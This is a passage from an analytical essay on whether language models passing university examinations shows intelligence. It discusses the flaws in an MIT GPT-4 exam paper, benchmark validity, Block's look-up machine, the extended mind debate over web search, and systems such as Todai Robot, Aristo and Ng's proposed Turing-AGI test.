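The students found at least ten questions that nobody could have answered from the information provided. One required a comparison with an earlier problem that was missing from the data, and another was a statement with no question. With ten of the 288 questions unanswerable, an honest score could hardly have exceeded 96.5%. The students also found 14 duplicates, some identical and others differing by only a few characters.

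The few-shot examples were a more serious problem. For each test question, the software searched the collection for the most similar questions and put them into the prompt with their solutions. The students measured the overlap between a question and an example by dividing the length of the longest run of characters they shared by the length of the shorter text. A 300-character question that shared a run of 285 characters with a longer example would have an overlap of 0.95. Many questions had very high overlaps, so GPT-4 sometimes only needed to copy or slightly adapt a solution in its prompt. This leak would have occurred even if GPT-4's training text had contained no MIT questions.

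The grading procedure revealed more about the answers. GPT-4 marked its own answers by comparing them with the official solutions. If it marked an answer wrong, the software tried another prompt, and then asked for criticism and revision. One of these later prompts told GPT-4 that its previous answer was incorrect. The code allowed up to five answers for each of three experts, or fifteen in total, whereas a real examination gives a student one attempt. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test set. Someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time, and at least once in fifteen attempts 99% of the time.

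The programmers also mistakenly swapped the question and the expert in the code for the prompts without examples, so the software told GPT-4 that it was the question and asked it to answer the expert's name.

The paper's own figures include another possible sign of unreliable marking. GPT-4 reportedly solved 91% of the open questions in the full set but only 81% of the multiple-choice ones. A lenient grader could produce this pattern, because a wrong multiple-choice answer is easier to spot than a gap in a long argument, although the open questions may also have been easier.

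The students then ran GPT-4 again with only the questions and began to mark its answers by hand, with help from outside experts. Of the first 96 questions, they marked about 58% correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives their result as 62.5%, against the 90% in the paper. A score of 62.5% equals 60 out of 96, so it may include some mostly correct answers. The students called their marking preliminary, but the gap is large, and similar examples in the prompt can't explain it because the 90% result did not use any.

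Iddo Drori, one of the paper's 15 authors, posted it on 15 June 2023 and withdrew it on 24 June. That day, three of his co-authors, all MIT professors, stated that he had posted it without the consent of many of the authors and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting. Their statement, quoted in Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." iSchools' *News Feature* (2023) reports that one of the professors, Armando Solar-Lezama, said MIT instructors had not given permission to use the course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

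Chowdhuri claimed that the paper had failed to show that a language model could pass MIT's courses, not that no model ever could. Models have improved greatly since then. In August 2026 a committee at MIT (2026) reported that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments used in its classes. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* states the finding more strongly, saying that AI can produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. The committee was concerned with teaching and did not run a controlled examination, but its members included MIT faculty who set such work. It warned that unrestricted use of AI could make some traditional assessments less reliable measures of what a student has learned.

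### Questions written after training

People who take examination passes seriously can answer the charge of contamination by using new questions. GPT-4 had already done well on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's earlier midterms. To rule out luck or undisclosed training data, he gave it an examination from a new undergraduate course on economic problems and public policies, for which he had set no earlier examinations. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got an A and the highest score in the class.

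This was one paper in one course, but the result is hard to explain as the recall of leaked answers. It is less effective against Chollet's argument, because textbooks and articles had covered the economics of public policy at length before Caplan wrote his questions. A new question about rent control can still call for a familiar argument. To make the test harder, an examiner would have to introduce something new, such as an invented market with unusual rules, and ask the examinee to work out the consequences.

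A defender might object that this standard is unfair, because students also prepare for familiar kinds of question and nobody discounts their marks for it. The strength of this objection depends on what the mark is for. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the specified task is the end goal. An employer who wants routine economic analysis may not care how many examples the system needed, but someone who wants to know whether it could master an undocumented subject has good reason to care.

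### A common factor in test scores

Another reply is based on correlations between test scores. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise these correlations with a common factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, or *g*. If language models show a similar pattern, their examination scores may reflect some shared ability as well as separate stores of facts about law, medicine and physics.

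In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for this pattern in 591 language models, using 12 tests of reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Scores on the different tests correlated positively, and they found a strong general factor and a narrower one that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

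The result counts against the idea that each examination score reflects an isolated trick, but stored knowledge could still explain it. Large libraries tend to have more books than small ones on law, medicine and physics. If a researcher scored libraries on how many questions their books could answer, the scores across subjects would share a common factor that mostly measured the size of the collection. Larger language models have often been trained on more text, so their scores could rise together for a similar reason.

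Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor may reflect a shared efficiency in processing information, but leave open whether the models show mainly intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what training has already taught them. *Defining Intelligence* (2024), a related paper with Gignac as corresponding author, ties intelligence to success at novel goals and argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce artificial achievement or expertise instead. Intelligence and achievement are hard to separate in humans because more intelligent people usually learn more from the same schooling. Researchers could try to separate them in models by training the models on the same amount and kind of text and comparing how quickly they learn something new.

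### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

The dispute over what the common factor measures is about construct validity. A construct is a concept, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from performance. The same problem affects the benchmarks that AI researchers design for themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, which undermined the claims they drew from the results. According to the review, a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. The paper includes a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

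University examinations have some advantages over such benchmarks, since they follow a syllabus and experienced teachers usually mark them. But evidence that they work for students does not necessarily apply to language models, which is also true of other tests designed for humans. An examiner who wanted to test a model's reasoning about contracts would need to show that the exam rewarded reasoning more than recall of well-known cases, for instance by checking whether the model's marks fell on cases with unusual facts.

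Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a recent method meant to make this kind of analysis routine. It profiles both benchmarks and models along a set of broad capabilities, and researchers can then use a model's profile to predict its results on tasks outside the original tests. The method could help show whether two university examinations with the same pass mark make very different demands on knowledge and reasoning. Accurate predictions on unfamiliar tasks would also be better evidence of a general capability than a high mark alone, though they would not show how efficiently the model had acquired it.

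## The view that search tools make a pass less impressive

Suppose a pharmacology exam has a pass mark of 50%, and a language model scores 45% from its stored knowledge and 65% with a web search tool. Students took the same exam without books, notes or phones. People who discount the model's pass say that it passed because it could search the web, which contains much of what the students had to learn, and that students with the same access would also have scored higher. They add that the model may not have understood what it copied, and that the 65% score does not show how little it could recall.

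### Three claims about search

This objection combines three claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others.

The fairness claim is that a model with search shouldn't be compared with closed-book students. This holds only if the students worked closed-book and search raised the model's score enough to matter. In the example it did, because the model would have failed without search. If the model had scored 85% without search and 87% with it, the comparison would still be slightly unfair, but the model would have passed either way. An examiner could let the students search too, but some unfairness would remain, since a student can read perhaps a few dozen pages in three hours and a program can request hundreds.

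The substitution claim is that search can replace the understanding that the examiner wanted to test. For this to be true, some page has to contain the answer or something very close to it, the model has to find and reuse it without understanding it, and the marker has to be unable to tell. A question about which enzyme fluconazole inhibits easily meets these conditions. A question about a patient with liver disease who takes five drugs and stopped one of them last week probably doesn't, because no page describes her. The claim can therefore be true of only some questions on an exam.

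The masking claim is that search hides a weakness in memory or learning. This is true only if the model does clearly worse without search or cannot retain what it has looked up. It matters only if the examiner wants to draw a conclusion about memory or learning. A hospital that needs correct advice on drug interactions may not care where the model gets it. Someone who applies Goertzel's criterion has more reason to care, because students need what they learned in one course for the next. Philosophers who think a notebook can be part of a person's mind would deny that relying on one is a weakness.

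### Watson and the Todai Robot

The substitution claim was easier to defend before language models, when question-answering systems relied heavily on matching words in stored text. IBM's Watson won its *Jeopardy!* match, but Adams and colleagues point out that it wrongly answered a question about Chicago's two airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. They connect the mistake to Watson never having been to either airport.

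The Todai Robot project tried something closer to the student test. Japan's National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to find out whether a machine could get into the University of Tokyo (Todai). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives its targets as a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own entrance examination in 2021. The project's leader, Noriko Arai, explains in *The Limits of AI* that she wanted to show what AI could not do.

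In 2015 the system beat the national average for the first time, scoring 511 out of 950 on a mock version of the national test against an average of 416. Chang reports in *Robots can now get into college, surpassing human scores on standardized tests* that it did exceptionally well in mathematics and history, and had an 80% chance of admission to 441 private universities and 33 national ones. Univ Journal gives the result as a deviation score of 57.8, which is about 0.8 standard deviations above average on a Japanese scale where the average is 50 and each standard deviation is 10 points.

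Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) note in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that researchers modified or annotated some of the project's questions before giving them to the software. An annotation might record that "it" in a physics problem refers to the block and not the table. Whoever adds this does a little of the reading that the examination tests, so the system did not do all of the work itself.

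The mathematics program's result is hard to explain by retrieval, because a new mathematics problem rarely has its solution in a textbook. The program had a deviation score of 76.2 on an essay-style mock of the University of Tokyo's own examination, and Univ Journal reports that the whole process was automatic, from interpreting the question to writing the answer.

The project stopped trying to get its system into Todai in November 2016. The system scored 57.1 in that year's mock test, no better than the year before. *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reports that it did much better in physics but worse in mathematics, and that Arai attributed the result to the software's limited reading comprehension. She told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

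The project therefore only partly supports the substitution claim. *The Limits of AI* places the system in the top 20% of final-year school students, although it did not solve the questions by understanding them. An ordinary pass evidently does not require understanding. But the system did not get into the University of Tokyo, so the harder examination did detect the lack of understanding. That evidence is now dated, because ChatGPT has since outscored the university's best human applicants.

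### How Aristo answered science questions

Aristo, a system built at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, answered multiple-choice questions from New York State's school science examinations. Its developers published a score for each of its main components, which shows more precisely how well retrieval could do by itself. Most of Aristo's eight components, called solvers, attempted every question, and another program combined their confidence in each option into a final choice.

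The retrieval solver was the simplest. It combined the question with each option and used a search engine to find matching sentences in a collection of some 50 billion tokens, mostly from the web. A sentence counted only if it shared at least one significant word with the question and one with the option. The solver chose the option whose best sentence had the highest score. One question offered mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances and climate changes as possible causes of infections. The collection included the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection," so the solver could find the answer without knowing what an infection is.

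A second solver measured how strongly words in the question were associated with words in each option. For two expressions *x* and *y*, it calculated their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that both expressions occur within the same ten words, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose "infection" and "microorganisms" each occur in one of every 1,000 ten-word stretches. By chance they would occur together in one stretch in a million. If they actually occur together in one in 50,000, the ratio is 20, and the PMI is the logarithm of 20. The solver averaged the PMI over all the pairs and picked the option with the highest average.

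Some other solvers extracted short statements from text, such as "Moon orbits planets", and linked them into a chain from question to answer. Others judged whether a set of sentences implied an answer option. The newest two, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, used early language models. The developers usually gave these models up to ten sentences from the retrieval solver along with the question.

| Component | Grade 8 score | Grade 12 score |
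|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver | 66.6% | 41.2% |
| Word association (PMI) | 69.1% | 47.0% |
| Linked statements (TupleInference) | 61.4% | 35.4% |
| Implication from several sentences (Multee) | 68.9% | 56.0% |
| AristoBERT | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Full system | 91.6% | 83.5% |

New York State counts 65% on the whole examination as meeting its standards. If the same mark applied to the questions Aristo attempted, the retrieval solver would just have passed the Grade 8 test. The margin is small given a sampling error of about four percentage points on only 119 questions. Aristo also skipped questions that had diagrams or required written answers. Even so, a program that only matched words scored roughly a passing mark, which strongly supports the substitution claim at this level. In Grade 12, the same program scored only 41.2%, where random guessing would score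 about 25%.

The full system scored 25 percentage points higher than the retrieval solver in Grade 8 and 42 points higher in Grade 12. That difference is what the other solvers added to search, and most of it came from the language models. Those models usually had retrieved sentences to work from, so the difference doesn't show how well they would have done closed-book.

Clark and colleagues also tested Aristo on ARC-Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), a set of 1,172 questions that both the retrieval solver and the word-association solver had answered wrongly. The full system scored 64.3%. So by 2019 a system with access to retrieved text could answer many questions that word matching could not, and not everything it did was look-up.

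Aristo's developers also ran tests with less favorable results. They trained a version of AristoRoBERTa that had only the answer options, not the questions, and it still scored 47.9% in Grade 12. When they added four wrong options to each question, chosen to confuse the solver, its scores fell by more than 40 percentage points, or by about 10 points after it had trained on questions of this kind. Asked for the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, it correctly chose "weather" from four options but chose "gradient" from eight. Clark and colleagues concluded that nobody had a precise enough notion of reasoning to establish how far Aristo reasoned.

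### Block's look-up machine

The philosophical basis for distrusting look-up is older than these systems. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it. He opposed a definition he derived from the Turing test, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. As a counterexample, he described a machine with this capacity but no intelligence.

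The machine depends on the limit to how much a person can type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. In some of them, everything one party types is sensible. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers who list all the conversations of this kind and record them on tape, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

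When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds every recorded conversation that starts with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour, always replying sensibly. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

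Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. The difficulty is the number of possible conversations. He takes an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

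Another objection is that the argument would make every computer program unintelligent, since people write them all. Block replies that a machine designed with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents did a lot to produce it. But in the look-up machine, a programmer thought of each clever pun beforehand. Block also denies that a machine must work as humans do to be intelligent. Martians who processed information very differently could still be intelligent, and his argument excludes only some kinds of processing.

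Block uses the example of a man called Jones to show that people already use the word this way. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he appears to play brilliantly without working out a single move. Block concludes that a performance is misleading as a sign of intelligence "to the degree that" it merely echoes the intelligence of another system.

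### Web search compared with Block's table

A model that finds the examination's marking scheme online and copies it is very close to Block's machine, because someone else thought of the answer beforehand and the model only had to match the question. This search-time contamination is the clearest case in which search makes a pass less impressive, and it also makes the substitution claim true by definition.

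Most searches are less like this, because the web has no exact answer to most new questions, whereas Block's table has a reply to everything anyone could say. A calculation with six details that can each take ten values has a million versions, and any one website is unlikely to have them all. A search engine also returns pages rather than a reply, so the model still has to choose a page and apply it to the question. Block's programmers did all the equivalent work for his machine in advance.

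Block's phrase "to the degree" lets an examiner discount some answers more than others. A copied definition is nearly all echo, while an answer that applies a textbook's account of warfarin to an unusual patient the textbook's author never considered is only partly echo. A student's open-book answer is likewise partly echo and partly the student's own.

A search tool, unlike the table, can also let a model pass the question to someone else. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. An ordinary web page is like the table, since its author wrote it before the examination. But a model that posts the question on a forum, or sends it to another AI system, is using the equivalent of a radio. Its answer shows even less about its own ability, because someone or something else has worked on that question.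 An open-book rule that simply permits "the web" may allow both reading existing pages and sending the question out.

The length of the test matters as well. Block's table grows by an enormous factor with every sentence added to a conversation, and he accepts that at some test length the machine would be so big that enlarging it would make it collapse into a black hole. A single written paper is short and often resembles past papers, so stored answers may cover a lot of it. They would be much harder to prepare for several years of coursework in which each tutor responds to what the student has just written. Block's logical point also applies to a whole university degree, but the practical worry is mainly about examinations.

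### Search as a cover for weak memory

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, contains the most developed version of the masking claim. It uses the term "capability contortions" for when an AI system compensates for a serious weakness in one area with a strength in another, which can make the system look more general than it is. Retrieval is one example because, according to the paper, it hides two separate weaknesses of memory.

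The first is that models can't reliably access the knowledge in their own parameters. They hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. One of the paper's test questions is what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never campaigned there. With a search tool, a model might find no trace of the campaign and answer correctly, while without the tool the same model might invent a strategy.

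The second weakness, which Hendrycks and his co-authors consider more critical, is that models have no lasting memory of their own experience that they can update. A person can summarise the ending of a friend's draft novel the day after reading it, but a model typically can't unless software has saved the draft and puts it back into the text the model is processing. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that retrieval can work on private documents like this one, but they regard it as essentially a way of fetching facts from a database and no substitute for the memory that learning requires.

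*A Definition of AGI* scores models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage and 4 for long-term memory retrieval, which here means recall from the model's own parameters. All four points were for fluency, such as quickly listing many uses for a pencil, and neither model scored anything for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but none of the improvement was in long-term memory. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and the project page still had the revised figures in August 2026. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and these scores don't measure the newer models' memory.

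The totals also depend on the paper's decision to weight all ten abilities equally, though it says other weightings could be reasonable. It recommends reporting the score for each ability as well as the total, because a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would still have a form of amnesia.

A search tool can hide hallucination that a closed-book paper would expose, at least if the marker penalises confident errors. But a closed-book paper taken on a single day reveals almost nothing about memory storage, because the examinee doesn't have to retain anything from one day to the next, so search hides nothing about memory that the examination would have shown. The lack of lasting memory would show over a whole course, when a lecturer in week ten refers to a discussion in week two.

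### A pass without search

None of the three claims applies to a model that passes without search or documents to consult. It worked under the same rule as the students, had no page to copy from, and could not use search to make up for a poor memory. If the model in the pharmacology example had scored 60% without search, its critics could discount the extra marks it gained from the web, but they would have to accept the pass.

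They can still reply that the model's parameters are a kind of library that it takes into the examination room. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) notes that only retraining can change what the parameters hold, unlike the contents of an outside collection. But this practical difference doesn't show that recall involves more understanding than search does. Watson had no internet connection during its *Jeopardy!* match, yet it searched a huge collection of documents on its own computers.

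Block's machine would also count as closed-book, because it uses only its own tape. His argument applies to any system that repeats answers other people have worked out, whether those answers are on a website or inside the machine, so it gives no special reason to distrust web search.

The library comparison also has a weakness, because a library keeps its books whole. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, far too little for a table of replies to every possible question. To answer a new question closed-book, it has to construct at least part of the answer from patterns that many texts share. Block allowed for something like this. He suggested that a hybrid machine, with a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks", might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. A critic can say that a language model is such a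 machine with a very large bag. An examiner who wants to find out has to vary the questions, because turning off the search tool doesn't remove any of the tricks.

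## The view that using search is part of the ability tested

Students may use a library and the web for most of their degree work, including essays, laboratory reports and dissertations, and a dissertation that cited nothing would probably fail. Graduates also look things up at work. A pharmacist who guessed at a drug interaction instead of checking an available reference would be doing the job badly. On this view, a model that searches during an examination is using a skill that universities teach and employers expect, and it deserves credit for using it well.

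Searching well is also harder than it sounds. For the patient with liver disease who takes five drugs, the examinee has to decide which of the ten possible pairs are worth searching for. It also has to realise that the drug she stopped last week can go on affecting the others for days. One page may give advice that applies only to patients with healthy livers, and another may contradict it. The examinee then has to work out the answer from several pages that each cover part of her case.

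A comparison can separate a model's ability to use search from the quality of the search engine. Suppose two models both score 45% on an exam without search, but with the same search engine one scores 55% and the other 70%. The search engine can't explain the difference, so the second model must have written better queries, chosen better pages or made better use of them.

However, most closed-book exams would be poor tests of the ability to search. If candidates can use the web, they can find out which enzyme fluconazole inhibits with one obvious query. To test search, a university would have to write new questions as well as change the rules.

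### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers go further and argue that an outside resource can be part of the mind that uses it. The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind*, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998).

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button, which differs mainly in being outside the skull. They conclude that anything in the world that does a job we would readily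 call cognitive if it happened in the head is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Their main example applies the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

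Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They reply that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and that in both cases the extra step complicates the explanation without improving it.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every readily available source of information as part of a mind. They identify four features of Otto's use of his notebook, and a model's live search tool has few of them. A file of notes that an agent keeps for itself has more.

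| Condition | Otto's notebook | Live web search | An agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Varies: a model often answers without searching | Only if the agent reliably opens the file |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Mostly, though some pages are blocked or hard to find | Yes |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | Yes | Not if the model searches carefully | Usually |
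| He accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there | Yes | No: other people wrote the pages | Yes, if the agent checked what it wrote down |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually trusting, reliant on computers and skilled with them. They considered the fourth condition debatable, and Clark lists only the other three in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics. He still excludes mobile access to Google, because people don't, or shouldn't, automatically accept its results.

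A developer could make a model meet the first condition by forcing it to search before every answer. Automatic acceptance is more awkward because it conflicts with the case for search as a skill. That case counts judging sources among the abilities that search exercises, but a model that judges its sources does not accept them automatically. Careful searching therefore weakens the case for treating the web as part of the model's mind. A model that accepted every page would meet the condition but would endanger the patient with liver disease.

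Clark has since helped to apply the theory to a language model. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored each passage with a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, a program converts it into the same kind of list and finds the passages whose lists are closest. It then gives an older OpenAI model the question along with either 20 paragraphs or five longer sections.

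Digital Andy's answers depend on this outside store, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system. Their conclusion may not apply to every model with a search tool, because such a model can write its own queries and choose which pages to open, whereas Digital Andy relies on a separate program that retrieves information the same way each time.

### Being coupled to a tool

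The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole argument in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke question, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?", and attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a person's cognition from the fact that the person interacts closely with it. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

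Adams and Aizawa say that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, so a theory of the extended mind needs a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because their meaning comes from the conventions of English. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and other tools. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list better than the others, but a notebook stores all of them equally well. Piredda (2017), who defends the extended mind against them, explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that extended cognition is logically possible but deny that it occurs.

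Their test excludes web pages because the words and pictures on them get their meaning from convention. It might also exclude the language model, whose parameters came from processing conventional text. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the model has a meaning of its own. A critic who used the test to discount an open-book pass might therefore have to discount a closed-book pass too.

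Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the dispute is largely a misunderstanding. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think, but it is part of a system that does, and Otto's notebook doesn't have to think either. The conditions on coupling are meant to establish when a resource belongs to such a system, and Clark agrees that most kinds of coupling are not enough. On the question of meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed pages that they can read later. He thinks everyone would count this as memory, although the stored words get their meaning from convention.

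Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", which roughly means answering for what it says. Universities already hold students responsible in this way. A student who copies a false claim from a website loses the mark and can't blame the website. A model can check a claim and withdraw it, but it is unclear whether that amounts to taking responsibility.

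Examiners can give credit for skilled searching without deciding whether a search tool is part of the examinee's mind. A scalpel is not part of a surgeon's mind, but a test of operating skill still has to provide one. If Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa are right, they refute only the stronger claim that taking away the search tool removes part of the examinee.

### Wheeler on the examination hall

In *Thinking Beyond the Brain* (2011), Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, asks what the extended mind would imply for examinations of human students. He begins with an experiment in which Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues had people type forty trivia statements into a computer. They told half the people that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would delete them. People who expected deletion later recalled more, while asking people to remember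 the statements made no significant difference. A further experiment suggested that people who had not memorised a statement tended to remember where to find it.

Some newspapers treated the findings as a sign of mental decline. Wheeler thinks this use of memory suits a world in which finding the right information in time arguably matters more than remembering it.

He then considers what a university could allow in the examination hall, from pen and paper to calculators, web access and the students' own smartphones. Swimming's governing body banned full-length bodysuits after the 2009 World Championships, having said that the sport is essentially about the athlete's physical performance. An examiner could similarly ban every aid to the brain. But pen and paper already let people solve problems they could not solve in their heads, and some examinations permit calculators. Examiners therefore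 need a reason for allowing some aids and banning others.

Wheeler rejects the idea that technology is cheating because it is artificial. He follows Clark in regarding humans as "natural born cyborgs", who have always combined their brains with tools. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) similarly claims that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". These claims are about people, so they don't directly justify letting a language model search. That justification has to come from the purpose of the examination.

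Another rule would allow a shared search engine but ban a student's own phone, with its personally organised information. On Wheeler's reasoning, this is the wrong way round, because technology that fits one person's habits and interests is more plausibly part of that person's mind than a generic search engine is, and "surely we want to allow that into the examination hall". But a student could fill the phone with model answers, and marks would then depend partly on who had compiled or bought the best collection.

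Examiners usually ask what they are testing for, such as basic arithmetic or advanced mathematical reasoning. Wheeler thinks they should also ask whether they are testing the brain alone or the brain together with its tools. He accepts that they may sometimes want to test the brain alone, and should then ban the technology. But he suggests that education should concentrate on the brain and its tools together, which gives "extremely good reasons" for having more technology in examinations.

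One reason to test the brain alone is that a person keeps the same brain when their tools change. A student may lose their phone or take a job where the employer forbids phones. Similarly, a hospital might run a model on a network without web access, and would then need to know the model's closed-book score.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In January 2026 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test, a test of AGI in which the examinee may use the web throughout. He describes it in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the opening letter of *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), an issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch.

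The examinee is either a machine or a skilled human professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and the video-calling program Zoom. The judge sets several days of undisclosed work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng allows internet access because he wants the test to resemble remote work. He compares the setup to what an employer might expect of a remote worker whose computer works except for the webcam. He writes that most people think of AGI as a computer that is as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Banning the web would make the test less like that work and would also handicap a human professional.

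The same access would let a machine use the equivalent of Block's two-way radio, and Ng sets no rule about this. Employers often want workers to ask colleagues for advice, but a machine that forwarded every call to someone else would show only that it could find someone competent.

### An unaided model or a working system

Ng's test measures a working system, unlike a closed-book examination, which measures a model without outside help. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott separates the two in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. A language model connected to a calculator will probably do arithmetic more accurately than the same model alone. If someone reports the result with the calculator as "language models can do arithmetic", a school might use the model without one and get wrong answers. For the same reason, a pass with web search is a result for the combination of the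 model, its search tool, the software that connects them and, as Trott suggests, at least the pages the model opened.

People are right to discount a pass with search if they want to know what the model can do from its stored knowledge. A researcher studying what a model learned in training, for example, would spoil the measurement by switching search on. But accepting the pass is right when the question is how well the system will work with search available. A hospital that will always run the model with a drug database learns little from its closed-book score, and could reject the best system by relying on it.

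Giving students and models the same access to search settles only one of the three objections to it, that the model had help the students lacked. Even this requires the examiner to limit how many pages each may open. Suppose the students in the pharmacology examination may also use the web under that limit, and they average 75% while the model scores 65%. The model has passed, though it did worse than the average student.

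If the students and the model can both use search, the objection that search can replace understanding applies to both. To address it, the examiner would have to set questions whose answers can't be looked up, or question the examinees about their reasoning. Equal access also leaves open whether search is making up for a poor memory. The examiner could check this by retesting the students and the model a month later without search or saved notes.

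Ng's test handles the first of these problems better than the second. Feedback over several days gives the judge chances to see whether the examinee understands the work. But the examinee keeps its computer, so it can save its training material and look it up again during the job. This is acceptable in a test of work because human employees do the same.

Goertzel's criterion does not require a choice between testing with search and testing without it, because most degrees include both. Students write a dissertation with the web available and sit some examinations without it. A machine's degree would be easier than its classmates' if it could search throughout, and harder if it could never search.

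## How AI systems have scored on university examinations

ChatGPT only just passed a second-year computer science exam in early 2023, but by 2026 it was outscoring the best human entrants to two of Japan's top universities. The tests differ too much in design for their scores to be treated as a single series. To interpret a score, it helps to know whether the model could search, who marked its answers, whether the markers knew a machine had written them, which students sat the same exam and what those students could consult.

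### Machine scripts among the students' scripts

Markers who know that a machine wrote an exam script may judge it more harshly, or may give odd answers the benefit of the doubt. In 2023, two groups of researchers avoided this bias by mixing machine-written scripts with students' scripts without telling the markers.

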